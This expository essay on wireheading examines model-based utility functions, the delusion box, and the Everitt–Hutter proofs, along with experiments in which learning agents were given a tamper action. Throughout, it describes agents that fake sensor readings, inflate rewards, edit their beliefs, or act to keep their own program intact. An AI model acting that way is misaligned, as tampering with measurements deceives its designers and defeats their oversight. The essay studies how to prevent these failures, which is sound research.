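# Model error and wireheading in agents whose utility is defined on a learned model

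## What are wireheading and a utility function defined on a model?

An agent wireheads when it raises its measured success by interfering with the measurement instead of improving what its designers wanted to measure. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a point for every minute its camera detects no dirt could cover the lens rather than sweep the floor. Wireheading is most worrying in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns to maximize a numerical reward. The reward has to reach the program through some physical channel, and a capable enough program may learn to tamper with it.

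In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposed a remedy in which the agent learns a model of its environment from experience. Its utility function (the rule that scores outcomes) takes the states of that model as input, instead of the reward that a reinforcement learner would use. A robot with such a utility function gains nothing from covering the lens, as long as its model still includes the dirt on the floor. The remedy therefore depends on a model that the agent had to learn through the same lens.

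### Agents, histories and utility

The theory uses a simple model of an agent that interacts with its environment in time steps. At each step t, the agent sends an action a_t to the environment and receives an observation o_t. The sequence so far, h = (a₁, o₁, …, a_t, o_t), is the agent's history, and it is the only information the agent has.

The agent does not know which environment it faces. It starts with a prior ρ, which assigns a probability to each candidate environment before the agent has any experience. A candidate environment is a program q that turns actions into observations. The agent rules out programs that fail to reproduce its history, and the remaining programs determine ρ(o | ha), the probability that it will observe o if it takes action a after history h. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the best-known agent of this type, sets ρ(q) = 2^(−|q|), where |q| is the length of the program,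 so short programs start with most of the probability. No computer can run AIXI, but theorists study it because faster hardware will not fix a fault that persists in an agent with unlimited computation.

A utility function u then gives every history a number between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, shrinks whatever comes later: a unit of utility k steps ahead counts for γ^k. With these the agent can work out what a history, or an action, is worth:

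v(h) = u(h) + γ · max_a v(ha)

v(ha) = Σ_o ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

The first line adds the utility of the present history to the discounted value of the best next action. The second line averages over the observations that may follow an action, weighting each by its probability. The agent takes the action with the highest v(ha).

Nothing so far specifies u. The simplest choice is the one used in reinforcement learning, where each observation includes a reward r_t between 0 and 1, and u(h) is the latest reward.

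### The rat and the lever

Larry Niven coined the word "wirehead" in a 1969 science fiction novella. Fifteen years earlier, Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, had reported that rats would work for an electric current to certain parts of their own brains. They discovered this by accident. Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, reprints the account Olds gave two years after the paper, in which an electrode missed its target in the midbrain and landed in another nerve pathway, and the rat kept going back to the corner of the box where it had received the shock.

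The researchers then withheld food from the rat for 24 hours and put it on a T-shaped platform with mash at both ends. The rat would get the current halfway down the right arm. It learned to go to that point, stopped there every time, and never reached the food. A rat given a lever that switched on the current pressed it about once every five seconds. When the experimenter cut the power, the rat pressed the lever about seven more times and went to sleep.

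Researchers first thought the current gave the rats pleasure. But according to *Seeking motivation and reward*, a later review, the same stimulation also makes animals run around and sniff, and many now think it drives a search for reward more than it provides enjoyment. The analogy with machines holds either way, because the lever produced a signal in the rat's brain that normally follows from things like food, but without the food.

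### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau formalized this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They gave a hypothetical agent a "delusion box", a device that sits between the world and the agent's sensors. The world sends out an observation o_e, the box applies a function d to it, and the agent receives o = d(o_e). Each of the agent's actions has two parts, a program for the box, which sets d, and an ordinary action in the world. At the start d leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can replace it at any step with a function that returns whatever the agent likes.

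To work out whether a reward maximiser would use the box, let P be the probability the agent gives to the box's existence, and let r be the average reward it earns if the box exists and it doesn't use it. All rewards are measured per step.

Suppose the agent programs the box to report a reward of 1 forever. The agent gets 1 if the box exists and at least 0 if it doesn't, so using the box is worth at least P.

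If the agent stays honest, it earns r in a world with a box and at most 1, the maximum, in a world without one. The expected value of honesty is therefore at most rP + (1 − P).

Using the box is certain to be better once P > rP + (1 − P), or P > 1/(2 − r). An agent that averages 0.8 by honest work will use the box by the time it is about 83% sure that the box exists. The figure is 67% for an honest average of 0.5 and 99% for 0.99, and only an agent that already earns the full reward honestly has nothing to gain from the box.

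These thresholds are upper limits. Ring and Orseau stack the comparison in favour of honesty, since they credit the honest agent with a perfect score wherever there is no box and the dishonest one with zero. Suppose instead that in a world without a box the agent earns the same amount whatever box program it sends along. The (1 − P) terms then cancel and any P above zero tips the choice. On the other side, the argument takes for granted that the agent has explored enough to push P as high as necessary. An agent too dull or too cautious to discover the box is safe from it. (Ring and Orseau offer their statements with "arguments", and they reserve the word "proof" for something stricter.)

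Removing the reward signal does not by itself prevent wireheading. Ring and Orseau also consider a goal-seeking agent, which receives no reward and scores 1 when its observations show that it has reached a goal, with each step of delay halving the value. If the box can produce those observations in fewer steps than actually reaching the goal would take, the agent fakes them. If faking takes 3 steps and reaching the goal takes 10, their inequality implies that the agent uses the box once P exceeds 2^(3−10), which is less than 1%. An agent that scores correct predictions also uses the box, because it can feed itself a sequence that is trivial to predict. Of their four agents, only the one that seeks knowledge does not use the box, since it learns nothing about the world from observations it has fabricated.

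A wireheading reward maximiser could also remain active. It needs to falsify only the reward, so it can keep observing everything else. Ring and Orseau also consider the possibility that events in the world may alter the agent's own program. They argue, for a simplified case, that the best reward maximiser then acts exactly like an agent whose only task is to keep its program intact, since it receives maximum reward for as long as nobody interferes.

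### Learning agents with a tamper action

The argument above concerns an ideal planner that compares its options and takes the better one. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) studied agents that learn by trial and error. They had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds used for testing. The agents were rewarded for reaching the goal, but they also had three artificial needs, which grew a little at every step and which they could relieve by seeing new views, grasping things and opening doors. Whenever the total level of need (the sum of the squares of the three) fell, the agent received a reward equal to the drop. Since the total began each episode at 0.75, an agent could never collect more than 0.75 from relief in one episode.

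In half of the runs, Metoyer turned an otherwise useless action, "done", into a tamper action that set all three needs to zero. Agents learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs with the tamper action and in 71 of 80 matched runs without it. In a second task, they learned in 0 of 20 runs with the tamper action and in 20 of 20 without it.

These agents did not behave quite like the rat on the platform. An agent that ignores the goal can get a return of at most 0.75. On 200 sampled layouts of each task, the best routes that tampered once or twice and then solved the task returned at least 1.46, after discounting. Solving the task would have given the agents more of their own reward, but they failed to learn to do it. Their choice among the seven actions stayed close to random instead of settling into steady pressing, and when their needs grew slowly they pressed "done" less often than chance.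 Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that a nearly random agent takes the tamper action often enough to keep its needs close to zero. On his account, the agent then has almost no further relief to gain, and the rare reward for reaching the goal is hard to detect among frequent small rewards.

A penalty of 0.1 per press restored the task in all 20 runs of one setting, whereas a penalty of 0.01 had restored it in only 3. These results all come from one learning algorithm, in nearly the same configuration, on two small tasks. Ring and Orseau's agent wireheads because doing so gives it more reward, but Metoyer's agents lost the task to an easy source of reward even though abandoning the task did not earn them more reward overall. A proof that an agent has no incentive to drop its task would therefore not be enough to predict how a learner will behave. None of these agents had a utility function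 over the states of a learned model, so the results do not test Hibbard's remedy.

### Reward, observation or state

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, points out that the rat's lever matches the delusion box exactly only for an agent with a reward signal. For other agents, the box is a natural extrapolation, and whether they are vulnerable to it depends on what they assign utility to. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the reward-signal case with a chess-playing agent that gets a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent agent will try to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one will realize that it can alter its sensors so that they always report a win.

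This player can either play properly, with a 70% chance of winning (an invented figure), or tamper. If it tampers, it fixes its reward wire at 1, puts a photograph of a won position in front of its camera, and loses the game on the board.

If it scores the reward, playing is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4 and tampering is worth 1. It tampers.

If the utility function scores the camera images, giving 1 to a picture of a won board and −1 to a picture of a lost one, the calculation gives the same result, except that the agent uses a photograph of a won board instead of the wire.

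If it scores the state of the board, playing is still worth 0.4, but tampering is worth −1, because it expects to lose the game behind the photograph. It plays. Everitt and Hutter call this a utility agent, and in their notation the contrast takes one line each. Write B for the agent's own beliefs, s for a state of the world and r for the reward it observes:

reward agent: V(a) = Σ_{s,r} B(s | a) · B(r | s) · r

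utility agent: V(a) = Σ_s B(s | a) · u(s)

The observed reward does not appear in the second formula, so the utility agent has no reason to inflate it. Everitt and Hutter compare the reward agent to a person who would enter Robert Nozick's experience machine, and the utility agent to one who would refuse. The machine, a philosophical thought experiment, would give anyone who entered it the most pleasant delusions but make them useless to the real world.

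What the second formula does contain is B, and B is the agent's belief. No agent has the state of the board available to it. It has a history, and from the history it has to work out what the board is probably like. Hibbard builds this into his definition. The agent finds the model that best explains its history, the model assigns probabilities to the states z that the world may have gone through, and the utility of the history is the average

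u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, model) · u(h, z).

For a single yes-or-no fact, such as whether the game is won, this is the probability of "yes" times the utility of "yes", plus the same product for "no". Defining a utility function on a model means calculating utility this way. Hibbard then used two worked examples to argue that such agents do not use the delusion box.

The utility agent refused to use the photograph because its model predicted that the actual game would be lost. Let p be the probability that the model gives to a won game after the tampering. The expected utility of tampering is then p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1, which exceeds the 0.4 from honest play when p is above 0.7. If the model distinguishes a photograph of the board from the board itself, p is near zero. If it treats every image from the camera as a view of the board, p is near one, and the agent props up the photograph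 just as the reward agent would, even though its utility function depends only on the board.

In a 2013 note, Hibbard grants that a utility function of this kind needs an accurate model, and adds that an agent with an inaccurate one would fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. That may well be true of many errors, but it is harder to accept for the chess player with the camera, whose model could be excellent on openings and endgames and wrong only about what a photograph is. Whether the remedy works depends on errors like this one, so it matters how accurate the model has to be, and about what.

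## Why should an agent that values states of its model leave its sensors alone?

A chess player with a camera can tell that a photograph is not the board only if its model represents the board itself. Hibbard took the idea from the way people care about things they cannot see. In the 2012 paper he mentions his dogs, who are out of sight as he writes. He cannot hear them, so he concludes that they are resting in the kitchen and are reasonably happy. If he watches a film that evening, he will treat its events as make-believe, and his opinion of the dogs will stay the same. He wanted an artificial agent to evaluate the world in this way, and he argued that it would have a reason to keep its sensors accurate.

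### From a history to a utility

The agent first has to settle on a model. AIXI keeps every program that fits its history and averages their predictions, but Hibbard's agent picks a single program. His programs can toss coins internally, so a program does not have to reproduce the history exactly. Instead it gives the history some probability, P(h | q). The agent chooses the program that is most probable given what it has seen, which by Bayes' theorem is

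λ(h) = argmax_q P(h | q) · ρ(q)

The first factor favours programs that fit the history well. The second is the prior, 2^(−|q|), which favours short programs.

Suppose the agent has observed 1, 0 and 1. A biased coin that produces a 1 with probability 0.8 gives this sequence a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A fair coin gives it 0.125, which is nearly as high, and has a shorter description, so the agent picks the fair coin. If the biased coin's description is ten bits longer (an invented figure), the biased coin starts out 1,024 times less probable. If four in five observations are 1s, it will become more probable than the fair coin after about 36 observations.

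Nobody knows an algorithm that always finds λ(h), so a real agent would have to search a limited set of programs and accept a good one. In his examples, Hibbard uses dynamic Bayesian networks, which describe the world as a set of variables whose next values depend on their present values and on chance.

The agent's protection from wireheading has to come from its utility function, which averages over the internal states that the chosen program, q₀, may have gone through. Choosing a single program does not protect the agent because, as Hibbard points out, Ring and Orseau's arguments apply equally to an agent that predicts with λ(h) and then scores its observations.

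The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned q₀. The function therefore begins as a description, such as "the variable that the sensor shows", which the agent later matches to part of its model. Until some time M, the agent follows a separate training utility that makes it explore and learn the environment. After M, it switches to the utility function its designer cares about.

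### Betting on a variable the sensor shows

Hibbard's second example is the easier one to calculate. The world contains a variable s, which is either true or false. It keeps its value for four steps, and then a fair coin sets it again. Two more variables, r and v, act as the counter that keeps track of the four steps. The agent has one sensor, o, and a switch, b. While the switch is off, the sensor shows s. While it is on, the sensor shows c, a value that the agent chooses:

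o_t = c_t if b_t is on, and s_t if it is off

The switch has no effect on s. At each step the agent bets on the next value of s, and it gets a utility of 1 if the bet is right and 0 if it is wrong.

An agent that leaves the switch off knows s on three steps out of four, because s has not changed since the previous step. On the fourth step it has to guess and is right half the time, so its average utility is (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. An agent that keeps the switch on sees only the values it chose itself, which carry no information about s. It has to guess on every step, so its average utility is 0.5.

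If the agent's utility function rewarded matching the sensor reading instead of s, the agent could bet on "true", switch the sensor to "true" and win every time.

| What the agent does | Average utility if the bet is on s | Average utility if the bet is on the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch off | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Looks when the coin sets s, and keeps the switch on for the other three steps | 0.875 | 0.875 |
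| Keeps the switch on all the time | 0.5 | 1 |

The middle row is not in Hibbard's paper, but it follows from his equations. Once the agent has seen the new value of s, it can learn nothing more from the sensor until the coin sets s again. If it remembers that value, it could fake the reading for the other three steps and lose nothing. The example therefore gives the agent a reason to look once every four steps, but no reason to either fake the reading or leave the sensor alone the rest of the time.

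The figure of 0.875 also assumes that the agent sees the current reading before it bets on the next value. In Hibbard's general framework, each action comes before that step's observation. The agent would then have to bet two steps ahead and would be sure of only two bets in four, which gives 0.75, still well above 0.5.

The agent learns to tell the world from its sensor partly by tampering with the sensor during training, when its utility function doesn't yet depend on the result. It can use the switch to fake the reading for a step or two. When it turns the switch off, the sensor goes back to the value it showed before, so something must have stored that value while the sensor was showing something else. From this the agent can learn that s and o are different things.

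### Betting on a variable no sensor shows

In Hibbard's first example, which again has three variables (s, r and v), the agent bets on the hidden variable r. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. With probability α = 0.99, s becomes true if exactly one of r and v was true at the previous step, and false otherwise. The rest of the time, s takes the opposite value. Two sensors show s and v, and the switch replaces both readings with values the agent chooses. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever its bet matches r.

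The agent first has to discover that r exists. When it leaves the sensors alone, they usually run through a repeating cycle of seven pairs of readings. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, too few to keep track of a place in a cycle of seven. If the agent overrides the sensors for a few steps and then stops, the cycle usually picks up at the place it would have reached anyway, so something other than the sensors must be keeping count. Hibbard wrote a short program to test 1,458 candidate sets of simple rules, and only the true rules reproduced the cycle. He concludes that after enough training the agent is very likely, but not certain, to learn the right model, because random flips in s might coincide with some of the agent's actions and lead it to believe in a connection that isn't there.

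Hibbard's Proposition 3 is that an agent with this model and this utility function will not turn the switch on. Let p be the probability, given the agent's history, that r is true. The best available bet wins with probability max(p, 1 − p), which is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and approaches 1 as p approaches 0 or 1. Turning the switch on hides s and v, which makes later estimates of r less certain and the bets worth less. The agent has to keep observing to "sharpen the probabilities" in its utility function, as Hibbard puts it.

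Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, adds that even one step with the switch on leaves the agent slightly worse off, since s may have flipped while the agent couldn't observe it. After one such blind step, the agent's next prediction is right 99% of the time. An honest agent's prediction is always right, because r copies the previous value of s, which that agent has already seen. (Hibbard gives 99% for the honest agent.) After 70 blind steps, 40 of the 70 possible flips affect the current value of r, and the prediction is right only if an even number of those 40 happened, which has probability (1 + 0.98⁴⁰)/2, or about 72%. After several hundred blind steps, the agent is close to guessing.

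The agent has an incentive to keep observing only because of the 1% chance of a flip. If α were exactly 1, an agent that had learned the rules and its place in the cycle could predict r forever, and it would lose nothing by leaving the switch on. Hibbard concedes in both works that the agent's utility function gives it no reason to keep observing a deterministic environment it has already learned. In the book he replies that our universe is fundamentally stochastic, so no agent will ever predict it perfectly.

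That reply helps only while the agent is still uncertain about the variable its utility depends on. The betting game with the coin is stochastic too, yet the agent there needs its sensor only one step in four. A chess player that has seen itself win, and whose utility depends only on the result of that game, has no further use for its camera, however random the rest of the universe is.

### When is information worth having?

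Hibbard's "sharpen the probabilities" is a case of I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free evidence cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) calls this theorem a cornerstone of decision theory. The betting game shows why it holds. Suppose the agent thinks r is equally likely to be true or false, and that looking at the sensors will move its probability for r to either 0.9 or 0.1. Its best bet wins half the time if it doesn't look and 90% of the time if it does, whichever way the probability moves.

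*Informational Substitutes* (2017) gives the general version. Let G(p) be the expected utility of an agent that has belief p and acts optimally. For any decision problem, G is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points of its graph never runs below the graph. By Jensen's inequality, the average of G over the beliefs the agent may end up with is therefore at least as high as G at its present belief. Everitt and Hutter cite the data processing inequality, a result from information theory by which tampering with a signal can make it less informative but never more.

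Good's theorem holds only if gathering the evidence doesn't itself reduce utility and the agent's actions don't change the probabilities of the states it is trying to learn about. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* notes that extra information can lower expected utility when the second condition fails, as it can in games against other players. Hibbard's examples meet both conditions, because looking doesn't reduce utility and the agent's actions never affect s, r or v. In the hidden-variable example, one more look is worth about 0.01 to an agent that has been watching all along, so the agent would skip some looks if each one reduced its utility by 0.02.

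The examples are also special because both utility functions reward the agent for guessing correctly, which gives it a reason to want accurate information. Designers will usually want the world to be a certain way, and Hibbard himself suggests a utility function that gives 1 when a man named John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. If the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that he is healthy and it can do nothing for him, a medical test has no value to it. The test will move its belief to 1 or 0 with equal probability, so the average is still 0.5. G is a straight line in this case. If the agent instead has two medicines, each of which cures a different disease and is useless against the other, the test becomes valuable because the result determines which medicine it should use. An agent with this kind of utility function wants informative sensors only when their readings could change its actions.

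This leaves a more worrying possibility. If the agent gains nothing from an honest test, might it prefer a forged one that always reports good health? It would not, if its model is right about the forgery. When the agent considers an action a, its model predicts which observations may follow and what it would believe after each of them. These beliefs have to average out to what it already expects:

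Σ_o ρ(o | ha) · P(healthy | hao) = P(healthy | ha)

If the agent forges the report, its model predicts the good news with certainty, whether or not the man is ill. The news is therefore no evidence about his health, and the agent's belief that he is healthy stays at 0.5. The agent can raise the right-hand side only by picking an action that makes the man more likely to be healthy. The equation holds as long as the agent uses the same model to predict its observations and to interpret them.

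Everitt and Hutter make a similar point about agents that are still learning what to value. Seeing milk in the fridge should make you more confident that it is there, but deciding to look should not. Their example of self-delusion is someone who looks in the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of their eyes.

An agent that values states of its model has two reasons to leave its sensors alone. Tampering brings it no benefit, because a forged reading does not change the world variable, and it deprives the agent of the real readings it needs to act well. Reward maximizers have the second reason too. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that when an agent and its reward function share observations, the agent's need for information partly discourages it from falsifying them. That discouragement disappears if the reward function has its own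 sensor, and Ring and Orseau's reward maximizer avoids it by falsifying only the reward. The second reason would therefore not be enough by itself, but a utility function defined on the model also removes the benefit of tampering.

### A proof that tampering brings no benefit

Hibbard concedes that he argues from examples and has no proof for a broad class of agents. Everitt and Hutter prove the first of the two arguments in an appendix to their 2016 paper. They split each state of the world into two parts. One is the delusion d, which is whatever the sensor does to the signal, and the other is the inner state š, which is everything else. A utility function is "inner state based" if changing d alone never changes the utility. For such a function, their Theorem 22 states that the value of an action is

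V(a) = Σ_š B(š | a) · u(š)

where B is again the agent's belief about what the action will lead to. The proof takes one step. The full formula is a sum over both š and d, but the utility is the same for every d, so the probabilities of the different delusions add up and d drops out.

It follows that two actions with the same effect on the chessboard have the same value, whatever they do to the camera. The agent will not lose a game to show itself a photograph of a win. But if it can win the game and also put up the photograph, under the theorem it has no reason to refuse, because Everitt and Hutter consider an agent that acts only once and so has no later decisions that might require the camera. Discussing a related agent, they argue that tampering usually takes deliberate effort that the agent could spend on something else, so an agent that gains nothing from tampering is unlikely to do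 it.

The restriction to inner states is necessary. Sensors are part of the world, so a utility function can depend on the state of the world and still reward a false reading. Everitt and Hutter's counterexample is

u(s) = d_s(u′(s))

Here u′ gives the true score, such as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and d_s is the delusion in state s, meaning any change the agent has made to its sensor. The function applies d_s to the true score, so its value is highest when the sensor reports 1 regardless of what happens on the board. An agent with this utility function is a utility agent by their definition, yet it wireheads just as a reward maximizer would.

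They also prove a version for utility functions that nearly ignore the sensor. If altering the sensor can change a state's utility by at most ε, then an action's value is within ε of what it would be if the sensor were unaltered. For the chess player, playing honestly is worth 0.4 and losing with a photograph in front of the camera is worth −1. Tampering could add at most ε to the −1, so ε would have to be more than 1.4 before the agent lost on purpose. A much smaller ε might be enough to make it play its best and tamper with the camera too.

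According to a footnote, Hibbard told Everitt and Hutter privately that his utility functions differ in spirit from theirs, although they think a similar argument covers both. Everitt and Hutter start with a state already divided into the sensor and everything else, and they assume that the utility function respects the division. Hibbard's agent starts with a history of actions and observations and has to find the division as it learns. Assuming the division makes Everitt and Hutter's theorem less open to objection, but it also leaves out the part of the problem that depends on learning.

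### What the model has to get right

Neither argument needs a model that is accurate about everything. If Hibbard's agent believed that α was 0.9 instead of 0.99, it would overestimate how quickly it loses track of r, and it would still leave the switch off. The arguments do rely on four premises:

1. The model has a variable for the world that is separate from the sensor reading. In the example with the coin, s and o are different variables, even though they always agree while the switch is off.
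2. The model represents tampering as a change to the reading only. In both of Hibbard's examples the switch appears in the rules for the sensors and nowhere in the rules for s, r and v.
3. The utility function refers to the world variable. The description "the variable that the sensor shows" has to pick out s. If it picked out o, the agent would do best by keeping the switch on all the time.
4. The agent remembers what it did to its sensors. A reading of "true" looks the same whether it came from s or from the switch, and only the record of the agent's actions can tell it which.

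Hibbard stresses the last of these. He thinks his results do not contradict Ring and Orseau's because the utility functions they studied depend only on observations. An agent whose utility function ignores its actions cannot account for having blinded itself.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* restates Hibbard's proposal for agents whose model may be a neural network. Such an agent compresses its history into a belief state, and the reward function takes that belief state as its input instead of the latest observation. The paper concludes that this solves the sensor tampering problem only if the reward function accurately computes from the belief state whether the agent has completed its task. Otherwise the agent may get high reward by reaching belief states that the reward function wrongly scores as success.

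An agent might also try to change the model that produces its beliefs. The same paper argues that it has no incentive to do so if it plans as though its present model will make all its future decisions, provided that the reward function stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. (Hibbard has a separate proposition that his agent would not choose to modify its own utility function.)

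The paper's example is a small grid world in which the agent should push diamonds to a goal area and can see only four squares at a time. The agent can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting one special square. The fake then stays in view wherever the agent goes, like a picture taped to a camera lens. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, all of them disappear.

A reward function that counted visible diamonds would lead the agent to cover its lens with fakes and go to the goal area. With a reward based on beliefs, the agent can do the intended task instead, because remembering where the real diamonds are helps its model predict what the agent will see. The agent's first observations were accurate, and its view may clear again later, when what it sees will depend on the real diamonds behind the fakes. If the agent's view had never been clear and never would be, representing the real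 diamonds would not improve the model's predictions.

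## Which model errors bring wireheading back, and which cause other failures?

Hibbard replies that a bad model gives an agent much simpler ways to fail than wireheading. His example is a pistol lying on a table. If he mistakes it for a hair dryer, he may shoot himself in the head while trying to dry his hair. This mistake requires no flaw in his values and no self-delusion to feel better.

Designers will probably run into other failures before wireheading. A robot that misjudges its braking distance, for example, will hit the furniture long before it works out anything about its camera. The crash contradicts the robot's prediction, so the robot can correct its model, or its designers can if the robot is too damaged to do so.

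The reply is weaker for errors that don't affect everyday predictions. Suppose something covered a cleaning robot's lens for one minute in every 10,000 of its training. A model that is wrong about all of those minutes and right about the rest still predicts 99.99% of what the camera shows. Its accuracy is this high only because the lens was rarely covered in training, and the robot can change that by covering the lens itself and leaving it covered.

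Testing removes the errors it detects, so most of the errors left after a lot of testing are ones it doesn't detect. Hibbard's design filters errors in a similar way. In the 2012 paper, Hibbard suggests that the agent could use the accuracy of its predictions to decide when to end its training and switch to its real utility function. A robot that keeps crashing would fail this check, but one that cannot tell a covered lens from a clean floor would pass if the lens was rarely covered during training. Hibbard also suggests that a mature agent could use the accuracy of its predictions to alternate between its real utility function and further training. A robot with its lens covered would not resume training, because a black picture is very easy to predict.

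### What each kind of error leads to

The table sorts errors by their effects on a cleaning robot whose utility function gives it a point for every minute the floor is clean.

| What is wrong | What the robot may do | Result | Would it notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model treats the camera image as the floor | Covers the lens | Wireheading | No, the image is just what it predicted |
| The model misjudges ordinary dynamics, such as how slippery a wet floor is | Skids into a table | Accident | Yes, usually at once |
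| The model overrates a place the robot has never visited | Goes there for nothing | Accident or wasted effort | Yes, if the robot survives and its sensors still work there |
| The model underrates such a place | Stays away | Missed opportunity | No |
| The model omits what an action does to the robot itself | Damages its own memory or program | Accident, which may lead to wireheading | Often not, because the damage may affect the part that would notice |
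| The utility function refers to the wrong variable | Works on that variable | Wireheading if the variable is a reading, otherwise the wrong job | No, the model may be entirely correct |

An agent's model can easily fail to distinguish a sensor reading from what it measures, because the two usually agree. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* gives the hypothetical case of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination without going there, so it stops driving. The paper uses the car to illustrate a reward that depends on readings. A car with a utility function over its model would do the same if the model had a single variable for both its position and its GPS reading. A second variable would make the model longer without improving its predictions on ordinary trips. Hibbard's preference for short programs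 therefore favors the single variable until the agent has seen the position and the reading differ, even though his remedy needs the model to distinguish them.

Errors about ordinary dynamics mostly lead to bad decisions rather than wireheading. If chance flips in the hidden-variable game lead the agent to believe that its bets influence the world, it may bet badly, but it has no new reason to touch its sensors. If the flips had coincided with its use of the switch instead, it might have concluded that the switch acts on the world, which is a more dangerous error.

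Agents can also overrate states that they have never visited, including states that do not exist. *Chasing Hallucinated Value* tested Dyna-style agents, which train on experience simulated by a learned model. A flawed model can simulate states that never occur, so no real experience will correct the values that the agent gives them. Three of the algorithms could adjust the values of real states toward those of simulated ones, and they struggled to improve their control in a small grid world and several standard test tasks. A fourth algorithm, designed to avoid such adjustments, seemed robust to model errors. The failure of the other three was not wireheading, because the agents pursued states they had overrated but did not interfere with any measurement.

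When an overrated state exists, the agent usually discovers its mistake by reaching that state, unless its sensors stop giving accurate readings there. For example, a robot that wrongly expects the floor to be clean once its lens is covered will see nothing to contradict this after covering the lens. Planning makes these errors more likely to matter because a planner searches for states that its model rates highly.

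An agent may also be wrong about how an action will change the agent itself. In the 2013 note, Hibbard explains why he does not become a methamphetamine addict. His model of the world predicts that addiction would change his motives, so that he would no longer value his health or his relationship with his wife, both of which he values now. If his model left out this change, the argument would no longer protect him. His drug use would begin as an accident, but he would then seek more of the drug deliberately. Because he would judge the result with his new motives, he might never see it as a mistake.

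Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, extend the worry to an agent's beliefs. They imagine a cleaning agent that gets more reward the tidier it believes the room is. If it can edit the memory that stores this belief, it might write in the most rewarding belief. It could also replace the program that updates its beliefs with one that always reaches the same rewarding conclusion. They say it is unclear whether correct Bayesian updating would remove the incentive to do this.

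Whether a more accurate model prevents wireheading depends on how the agent compares its plans. If it judges them by what it will believe after the edit, the edit looks attractive even with a perfect model, and the fault lies in the design. Better modelling helps only if the agent judges plans by what the room will be like, because an accurate model then predicts that the edit will not tidy anything.

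Majha and colleagues also ran simulations in which a special tile in a grid world corrupted either the agent's reward or its observations. Agents with limited computing power did not always discover that they could exploit the tile, but agents that planned far enough ahead used it consistently. This supports Hibbard's view of which failures come first, since a weak planner fails in other ways before it can wirehead. None of the simulations let the agent edit its beliefs, so we have only the theoretical argument for that route.

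Finally, the model can be right while the utility function refers to the wrong part of it. If the function's description of "dirt" matches the camera image, the robot covers the lens, which is wireheading. If it matches the contents of the dustbin, the robot empties the bin and ignores the floor, which is a failure but not wireheading. Hibbard says that if the description matches nothing, the agent may fail altogether or keep learning to try to find a match.

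A commenter on the blog post *clarifying wireheading terminology* claimed that agents that judge plans by their current values would reject every form of wireheading. Another objected that this depends on what the agent values, since it may put a high value on states in which it has tampered with whatever dispenses its reward. The second commenter was willing to bet that values derived from the language model GPT-3 would favour a plan such as typing a command that makes you feel amazingly good. More accurate predictions would not help here, because the agent may already know exactly what the command does.

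### Two models of the same switch

The following calculation is an illustration made for this text, based on Hibbard's game with the coin. The agent bets on s, which the coin sets every fourth step, and the switch b lets it show itself a value c on its sensor o. Suppose it is considering two models of the switch:

true model: the switch changes the sensor, so o = c while it is on and o = s while it is off

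rival model: the switch changes the world, so s = c while it is on, and o = s at all times

The rival model moves one clause, "c if the switch is on", from the rule for the sensor to the rule for the world. The two models are therefore about equally long, and a prior that depends only on length gives them about the same probability. They predict the same readings while the switch stays off or stays on. Their predictions differ only for what the sensor will show after the agent turns the switch off.

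If the agent never touches the switch, it averages 0.875 under both models. If it keeps the switch on, always shows itself "true" and always bets on "true", it wins every bet under the rival model and half its bets under the true one. Let p be the probability that it gives to the rival. An agent that averages over the two models expects tampering to be worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5p,

which exceeds 0.875 when p is above 0.75.

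Hibbard's agent uses only the more probable of its two models. It tampers once p exceeds 0.5, because it then treats the rival model as certain and expects 1 from tampering, compared with 0.875 from not tampering. At p = 0.6, it tampers but the averaging agent does not, because the averaging agent expects only 0.8 from tampering.

With more models, a single-model agent can go wrong even when the rival model is less probable still. Suppose the rival has probability 0.4 and two versions of the true model, which differ only in an irrelevant detail, have probability 0.3 each. The rival is the most probable model, so Hibbard's agent tampers, although it assigns probability 0.6 to the switch having no effect on the world. The averaging agent expects 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 from tampering and leaves the switch alone.

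Averaging is sometimes less safe than using a single model. If honest play is worth H, an averaging agent tampers when p exceeds 2H − 1, so it will act on a less likely model when it has less to lose. In Hibbard's general framework, where the agent must bet two steps ahead, H falls to 0.75 and the threshold to 0.5, the same as the single-model agent's. If the world were so hard to predict that honest play was worth only 0.55, the averaging agent would tamper once p passed 0.1, while the single-model agent would still tamper only above 0.5.

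The rival model could become probable by luck. Suppose the agent starts with p = 0.5 and uses the switch only twice in training, each time for a single step on which the coin sets s. When the agent turns the switch off, it sees the current value of s. This value always matches the one the agent chose under the rival model, but only half the time under the true model. One agent in four will see a match both times, and its p will rise to 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, which is above both thresholds. More practice would usually refute the rival, because only one agent in 1,024 would see ten matches in ten such uses.

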